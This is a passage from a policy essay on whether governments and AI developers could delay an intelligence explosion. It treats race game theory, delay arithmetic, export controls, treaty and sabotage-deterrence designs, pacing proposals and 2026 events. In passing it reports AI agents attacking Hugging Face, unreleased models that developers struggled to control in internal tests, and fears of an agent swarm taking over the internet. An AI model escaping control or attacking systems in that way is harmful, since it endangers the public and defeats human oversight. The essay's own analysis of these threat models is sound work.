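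An accident can also persuade people to build more capable AI. OpenAI expects models to take over most security work soon, "including defending against other models", and warns that other developers' systems will soon be as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who accepts both points has a reason to want stronger models for defence. Military planners may also want more capable agents, because agents that can break into a well-defended company by themselves would be useful against an enemy. At the September hearing, senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead.

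Public anger can change how governments develop a weapon without stopping the work, as it did with nuclear testing. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with two and a half times the force its designers had predicted. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. The outcry helped bring about a 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each carried out several hundred more.

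## If one company or country stops, do others carry on?

OpenAI's rivals kept training while it paused in August 2026. If rivals always do so, a halt by one developer only hands the work to another. This relocation argument has four premises:

1. Rivals are close behind the leader.
2. They want to continue.
3. They can continue without the leader.
4. The leader's halt does not change their minds.

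If all four are true, one developer's halt changes who starts an intelligence explosion but barely delays it. The same reasoning applies to a country that stops all its developers, with other countries as the rivals. One developer's halt could prevent an intelligence explosion permanently only if nobody else could ever do the work, so in practice the argument is about how long a halt would delay one.

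### From West Point to Anthropic

When Chalmers visited the US military academy at West Point, he asked cadets and staff whether the American government might prevent AI or AI+ because of the danger of an intelligence explosion. They agreed it would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Carl Shulman, a researcher who built on Chalmers's paper, added that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, which gives states a reason to pursue even very dangerous research.

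In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race mathematically. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI does no harm. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

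Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the rival, where e is the enmity between the teams. The rival therefore holds back only if s is no more than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 20 per cent before the rival has reason to undercut it. If enmity falls to 0.5, the limit rises to 40 per cent.

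The model explains why a narrow lead makes developers careless. But it assumes that rivals want to continue, because in the model some team always builds the AI.

In a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because the recipe for powerful systems is so simple. If every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would carry on. A month later, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while careless ones continued.

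In June Anthropic took a more favourable view of slowing down. In its *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. They expect Anthropic would do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They write that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less because it would change the front-runner without starting a wider deliberation. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it had no plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*. A conditional promise requires nothing of Anthropic until the condition is met, but anyone who sincerely accepted the relocation argument would make the same promise.

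### How long the delay would be

Suppose the leader is 24 months from some milestone, such as AI+, and its nearest rival is six months behind. If the leader stops and the rival keeps its pace, the milestone arrives after 30 months instead of 24. But the rival may have relied on the leader for ideas and for models to copy. If it works 30 per cent more slowly without them, it needs 30/0.7, or about 43 months, and the delay grows from six months to about 19 months.

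In general, if the leader is D months from the milestone, the rival is g months behind, and the rival then works at r times its old pace,

delay = (D + g)/r − D.

| Leader's distance from the milestone | Rival's gap | Rival's pace after the halt | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 months | Unchanged | 6 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 30% slower | 19 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 25% faster | None |
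| 24 months | 2 months | Unchanged | 2 months |
| 24 months | 2 months | 30% slower | 13 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 30% slower | 11 months |

About two thirds of the 19-month delay comes from the rival's slower pace, and a third from the gap between it and the leader. The relocation argument therefore depends less on how close rivals are than on whether they can keep up their speed on their own. The 19-month figure is probably a little high, because the rival could still copy what the leader had already done. If it covered the first six months at full speed and only then slowed, the delay would be about 16 months.

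A rival could also speed up if the leader stopped. The leader's customers would need another supplier, its engineers might change jobs, and its chips might become available to rent. If this made the rival 25 per cent faster, the halt would cause no delay.

A leader can stop briefly without being overtaken. If it pauses for three months, it still reaches the milestone first, after 27 months. If it pauses for a year, the rival gets there first, and the milestone is again delayed by six months. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) calls the short pause "burning a lead" and the long one "dropping out of the race". Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.

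### How close the rivals are

Several American companies have AI models of similar ability. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that this put Astra five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Astra did better on coding and was exceptionally good at hacking, so which company led depended on the task. Nobody can reliably convert index points into months of lead, and companies have unreleased models that outsiders cannot score. Still, the top companies overtake each other so often that the gap between them is probably a few months at most.

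Chinese developers are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that their best models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four months to fourteen. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, outranked Claude Opus 4.8 on the text leaderboard of Arena, a website where people vote for the anonymous answer they prefer. But the votes don't measure which model would be better at AI research, and Anthropic already had stronger models than Opus 4.8.

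### What rivals would lose

AI developers who are behind learn a good deal from the leaders, because knowing that an approach works saves them from trying many that don't. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek still released a comparable model, R1, about four months later.

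Followers can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Willison reports that Anthropic has since called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

Distillation helps a follower catch up with the leader but does little to help it overtake. If the leader stopped training but kept selling access to its existing models, rivals could copy those models until they caught up, but would then have to make further progress on their own. If only one American company stopped, rivals could copy another American company's models instead. A 30 per cent slowdown is therefore more plausible if a whole country stops than if one company does, though nobody has measured the effect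 in either case.

Chips would be a bigger problem for Chinese developers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The first rules covered only chips that combined high computing power with fast communication between chips, so Nvidia designed the H800 for China with slower communication. The government closed that loophole in 2023. In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei cited an outside estimate that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, and said he thought some had been smuggled. He believed export controls could stop a company from getting a million chips, but not from getting tens of thousands.

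Amodei wanted the controls partly because they would give American developers time for safety. With a two-year lead over China, he said, they could spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. If the countries were level, neither could wait without falling behind. He expected Chinese chipmakers to need 10 to 15 years to catch up. The American government has not always shared his priorities, and in January 2026 it loosened the rules to allow case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, a far better chip than those it had previously let China buy.

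Export controls can lengthen the delay from a national halt. Suppose all American developers stopped 24 months from the milestone, and a Chinese rival seven months behind could work at only half its previous pace for lack of chips and models to copy. The delay would be 38 months, compared with seven if the rival kept its previous pace. Export controls would not lengthen the delay if only one American company stopped, because they don't restrict its American rivals. They would also be less useful in a long halt, since China would have more time to build its own industry. And an American halt would leave a vast number of chips idle, which could speed up foreign developers if the owners were free to sell or rent the chips to them.

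### Whether rivals want to continue

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building AI whether or not the other does. Grace shows that whether this description is right depends on how dangerous the technology is. In her example, a side loses one unit by building AI, and takes ten units from the other if it builds alone. But if either side builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which each side loses ten. The table gives one side's expected result.

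| | The other side holds off | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold off | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

With these payoffs, when the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 per cent, each side should build if it expects the other to build and hold off otherwise. Below 45 per cent it should always build, and above 90 per cent it never should. But Grace made up the payoffs, and they make a disaster only as bad as losing the race, which is mild for a disaster. If a disaster meant a loss of 100 units, the lower threshold would fall to about 8 per cent.

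Carlsmith reaches a similar result with an example of two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. If the other country does, it is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, it is 10 per cent, and the eventual world order is a compromise between the ones the two countries would prefer. Suppose you value your own country's order at 1, the other's at v, the compromise at the average of the two, and extinction at 0. When the other country holds off, rushing has an expected value of 0.5 and holding off has an expected value of 0.45(1 + v). Holding off is better as long as v is more than one ninth, so you could value the other country's order much less than your own and still prefer to hold off.

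Carlsmith compares this choice to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best by cooperating but will each go after a hare if they expect the others to. Pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a government that is certain its rival will race has a reason to race, which gives the rival a reason too. Grace adds that if America would slow down were it not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

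Neither example works if a rival thinks the danger is small. As Carlsmith acknowledges, a government or company that doesn't believe in the risk will continue whatever others do, and wouldn't even want everyone to slow down. This is the best support for the premise that rivals want to continue, but it applies more clearly to governments than to the people doing the research. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, so many people in the race would apparently prefer not to be racing.

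### Whether a halt would change their minds

A company that behaves well may shame or alarm its rivals into doing the same. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a voluntary example works best when there is a threat of legislation, because one responsible company gives regulators a reason to go after the others. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied developing stronger models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within eight months. But a halt is harder to copy than a policy document, because it could put a company out of business.

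Amodei doubted that setting an example would work between America and China. A case from the Cold War supports him. In 1969 President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to follow. The Soviet government signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were still working in secret too. Amodei thought truly convincing evidence of danger to civilisation might change both governments' minds. He told people who want a pause that producing such evidence should be their first task.

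OpenAI's delay of Astra gave rivals an example of a company holding back a model, and some evidence of the danger. When OpenAI announced the delay on 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the evidence that later confirmed that rating, which was that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 28 August the company restarted a large training run that it had paused. It released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited group of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

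OpenAI's rivals carried on, and Meta released the model that outscored Astra on the general index. The delay may not have made OpenAI lose its place, though, because Astra scored no higher on that index than OpenAI's previous model. The case is also a poor test of a real halt. Less than four weeks passed between the announcement and the release, and OpenAI had made clear from the start that it would release Astra, so rivals had no reason to think the race was ending. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that people would need more than "a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge. Amodei also called for a slowdown in September, but he was worried about China and wanted others to join.

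David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that the two companies were the frontier and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he refused to offer anything in return. He opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and replacing product liability with an official approval process.

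Sacks was right that either company could stop alone without anyone's permission. Stopping together is legally riskier, because antitrust law might prevent competitors from coordinating a pause, as Felstead (2026) points out in Lawfare. Sacks's advice also fits badly with his January warning that a mass of state AI laws could lose America the race, reported in Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). A slowdown reduces America's lead by the same amount whether a legislature imposes it or a company chooses it. If both companies stopped for good, the length of the delay would depend on Google, Meta and the Chinese developers, who are probably months rather than years behind.

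## Could governments and developers agree on a halt and enforce it?

If Google, Meta and the Chinese developers stopped along with Anthropic and OpenAI, no rival near the frontier would be left to take over the work. A joint halt would need an agreement on what has to stop and a way to catch anyone who carries on in secret.

### What a halt has to cover

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it for AI research. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

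Restricting models to internal use would not slow an intelligence explosion and might speed it up. Serving customers takes many chips, which a developer without customers could give to its AI researchers. It would also lose revenue, so it would need patient investors or a government to pay for the work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

A ban on large new training runs would not be enough. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that lawmakers were assuming that capability comes from ever larger pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Developers were already getting gains by letting finished models reason for longer before answering. A halt would therefore have to cover pretraining, later stages of training, and the use of existing models for AI research.

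The main designs differ in whose consent they need and in what officials would have to measure.

| Design | Who must agree | What someone has to measure | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limiting training | The United States, China and other states with many chips | Computation per training run, and where the chips are | Inspections, sales records, informants |
| Limit on data-centre power | Every state that hosts large sites | Megawatts | Utility records, satellite images |
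| Threat of sabotage | Nobody | How close a rival is to superintelligence | Spying |
| National ban | One government | Whatever the law defines | Regulators, employees who report it |
| Capability limits that rise with safeguards | The leading developers, or their governments | Scores on agreed tests | Outside evaluators |

### Limits on chips and electricity

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. This limit is about three times the computation OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, so frontier training would end. The coalition would also ban research into better training methods, because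 these would let developers train more capable models within the limit.

The draft would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored site. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not reach it quickly.

A treaty also has to define what it forbids. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so under the draft, the parties would presume that a developer is trying to build superintelligence if it breaks the limits without permission from an international agency. Prosecutors would need to prove only that the work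 was too large and unauthorised.

Few factories make advanced chips, so governments could count new chips as they left the factory. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Monitoring would also have to improve as AI research became faster, because secret projects would need less time to finish. If inspectors, informants and spies together had a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project, they would catch 72 per cent of projects that needed a year but only 27 per cent of those that needed three months.

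MIRI's drafters concede that the agreement would give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, but they consider a race to superintelligence worse. They also acknowledged in 2025 that governments did not yet have the political will for the agreement.

Electricity is easier to check than computation, since a gigawatt site needs a substation and cooling equipment visible to satellites, but it is a crude measure. A 1 GW data centre full of H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about an hour. To make that run take a year through power limits alone, a government would have to limit the developer to about 110 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket uses. A power limit could slow the growth of the biggest sites, but enforcing a halt would also require inspectors who knew what the chips were doing.

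### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to restrain states without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect that if one state seemed about to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

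The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect, because a nuclear attack is hard to miss, whereas a government watching a rival's AI project has to judge from stolen documents and satellite pictures how close the project is to success. If it misjudges, it could strike too late or years too early. Satellite pictures might not reveal the decisive advance at all if it were better software running on existing chips, since that might require no new buildings.

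Past sabotage of nuclear programmes has mostly just delayed them. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Saddam Hussein put more money and people into a secret weapons programme. The threat of sabotage could be useful even if sabotage itself achieved little, because a state that feared for its data centres would have a reason to let inspectors check that it was not building superintelligence.

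### What one government can do alone

A national ban needs only one government's consent, and the American government has shown that it can take a frontier model off the market. On 10 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Dario Amodei's call for mandatory tests of the most capable models, including their ability to automate AI research. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order in June had described government access to new models as voluntary.

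The case shows that officials can stop sales of a frontier model without a new law, but not that they can stop training or an intelligence explosion. The models were off the market for 19 days, and Anthropic still had them at the end. Officials didn't have to find a hidden project, since Anthropic was selling the models openly, and the order did not apply to other developers. Claude was doing far more of Anthropic's research in August than in February, so any interruption to work inside the company was brief.

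LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to the use of powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process. It wants Congress to replace them, and discusses a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would regulate frontier AI safety. Senator Sanders's bill goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

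China also has some control over releases. Since 2023 its internet regulator has required companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public. Like the Commerce Department's order, that rule covers what companies sell, so it would have to change before it could stop a developer from training a model for its own use.

### Limits that rise as safeguards improve

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, so development would stop only while safeguards lagged behind. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

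Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, then over N words

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If the probability rises to one third, perplexity falls to 3. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power.

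Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but he had serious objections. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit would give developers a reason to want a bad score instead of a good one, and they could easily make a model worse at predicting text. Kaplan also expected the limit to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text. Human performance isn't a natural place to set the limit either, because in 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models.

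Measurement is a problem for other proposals too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI plan for federal rules because the plan explains how those rules would override state laws in much more detail than it explains the tests, thresholds and assessors that everything else depends on. Most of these tests, thresholds and assessors do not exist yet.

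Amodei prefers to limit speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI. Developers would have to wait before using a new frontier model to build better ones. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

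A compulsory wait sets a minimum length for each generation, however capable the models become. This would rule out an explosion in which each generation takes half as long as the one before. The table shows the total waiting time for a hundredfold improvement.

| Gain per generation | Generations needed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 49 | 1.9 years | 8 years | 12 years |
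| Doubling | 7 | 14 weeks | 14 months | 21 months |

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait for each new model absurdly short. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. If an intelligence explosion takes six more generations of Claude, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 12 weeks. The delay could be even shorter, because Anthropic's existing models can continue the research while each new one is held back. A 90-day wait that applied to every developer would be a much more serious obstacle if progress came in small steps, but developers could respond by combining improvements into fewer, larger steps.

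### What leaders promised in 2026

Calls for a slowdown multiplied in the second half of 2026, but they obliged people to do very little.

| Date | Statement or proposal | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| July | Statement by employees of frontier companies | Nothing |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay on pacing | Anthropic promises access for outside evaluators |
| 21 September | Declaration by 22 countries | They endorse the principle of human control over AI |
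| 23 September | Sanders's bill | Nothing unless it becomes law |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies promise controls and audits, with no legal force |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Signatories promise some outside testing and shared alerts |
| 23 November | Guterres's call for a global framework | Nothing |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman's proposal | Nothing until other developers agree |
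| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic adopts the 14-day wait and delays one training run |

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked for international work on the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but not for a slowdown itself. Published counts of the signatories range from 1,171 to 1,324. They included some of the people leading the AI race, such as Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

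In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI's growing ability to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that developers must slow down. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones of the time. He argued that an extra year or two of research on current models could now greatly reduce the risk. But he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Of his plan's three steps, only access for evaluators was a commitment. The other two were coordination among democracies and then with authoritarian governments.

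Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay the same day, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Altman also promised access for evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the international agreements Amodei had in mind, starting with the most feasible. Governments could ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing on testing models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

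At the United Nations later that month, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes these events and welcomes the calls, but asks governments for licences, criminal liability for executives and an end to recursive self-improvement.

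Trump's alternative was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and none of the four layers limits how capable a model may be. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", although Amodei called the accord only "a start".

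China's position is less clear. Trump and President Xi Jinping made some progress at their September summit, and Amodei welcomed a White House plan for a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. A few days later, Trump turned down calls for wider cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). China has been more willing to propose international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, suggested a world AI cooperation organisation, but it was meant to share the technology and coordinate rules, not to stop development. A halt at present levels would also leave Chinese developers behind American ones, which gives Beijing a reason to want relief from export controls in return for agreeing to one.

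Neither country joined the Paris Call in November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Even if they met his deadline, they would finish only about four months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

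### What developers did after September

Developers did not slow their releases. Anthropic introduced two new Claude models on 9 November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI released a stronger version of Astra, and a company spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow future releases.

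Training did slow in places. OpenAI's second pause ended in October. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei wanted to hold the company to a higher standard. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to safety work. The delay is better evidence of restraint than an essay, because it reduces Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic probably leads most of its rivals by more than six weeks, and it can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

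The announcement did not alarm investors. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. The company had raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock-market flotation on record. Altman said OpenAI was putting off its own flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. There is no sign of a cut in spending, though three months of spending is a weak test of whether companies intend to slow down, because they plan data centres years ahead.

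### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown to protect their position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote in response to Amodei's September essay that Amodei was making the case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". The charge has some force, because small companies would find it harder to afford auditors and embedded evaluators, and a freeze on new frontier models would keep the current leaders ahead. Musk, who endorsed the essay, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and so profits from its success.

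Anthropic's proposals could reduce the risk even though they benefit the company, just as aircraft inspections can be useful even if an airline wants them to keep out competitors. A better test is how much a proposal would burden the company making it. Giving evaluators access is a small burden for Anthropic, but a compulsory 90-day wait would be a much larger one, since it has one of the most capable models to put to work. The charge of self-interest hardly applies to MIRI's draft, which would end the frontier business of every existing developer.

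Many sceptics doubt that enough parties would ever agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's idea of a verified joint slowdown "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Amodei still regards a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

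The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's plan puts international coordination first. A domestic start would need only one government's consent and could give officials practice at measuring capabilities before they had to negotiate over them. Countries without frontier developers also have some influence. Aguirre wants them to bar unsafe companies from their markets, which would reduce those companies' revenue but not by itself stop their internal research.

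Supporters of a treaty can also point out that bitter rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles within about three years, and each posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Missiles are easier to count than training runs, though, and neither country expected a few extra missiles to decide the contest. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating.

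## How long could a halt last?

Chalmers thought people might well try to prevent AI or AI+, but he did not find it obvious that they could succeed indefinitely. Even if governments agreed on a halt, found the hidden chips and stopped every large developer, the halt could fail later because better methods made its limits useless or because governments no longer wanted to enforce them.

### How better methods erode a limit

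Most proposed halts limit the number of operations in a training run. The limit gets weaker whenever researchers find a way to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the number needed falls by a factor of g each year, after t years a cap of C operations allows a model that would have taken C × gᵗ operations at the start of the halt. With a cap of 10²⁶ and a threefold gain each year, developers could after three years build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations at the start. If the halt slows research to a 1.5-fold gain each year, the total gain is about 3.4-fold after three years and 58-fold after ten.

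The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches about the same rate from the falling prices of models that anyone can download. Other recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a range of 16 to 60. One reader objected in a comment that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, account for most of that result, because later developers could easily match them with much less compute.

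Developers might get much less than this under a cap. The 2024 study put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the gain it could explain in large runs came from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more as runs get bigger. If developers can't make their runs bigger, they stop getting these gains. Epoch AI uses the same experiments to calculate a rate of 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10²³ operations. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations and mostly left out improvements in data, which may explain much of the recent progress.

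| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | What a cap of 10²⁶ is worth after 3 years | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Illustration of slowed research | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 17 years |
| 2.23-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, at 10²³ operations | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 8.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2024 study | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.9 years |
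| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁹ | 3 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest estimate | 2.2 × 10³¹ | 1.7 years |

If the largest training runs now use about 10²⁷ operations, the cap of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty would cut them a thousandfold. In that case, the last column shows how long developers would need to get back to today's level from scratch. They could get there sooner by distillation, which uses existing models to train new ones. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it was distilled from, with 3 per cent of the training compute.

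Capping training compute at its present level would slow AI progress without stopping it. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year with training compute fixed. Each year under the cap would therefore delay progress by about five months. The estimate for better methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, however, so the delay could be anywhere from one month to ten.

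A limit on capability, such as Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity, would not erode in this way, because a better method would only bring developers to the limit sooner. But developers might game the score.

### What a ban on research would require

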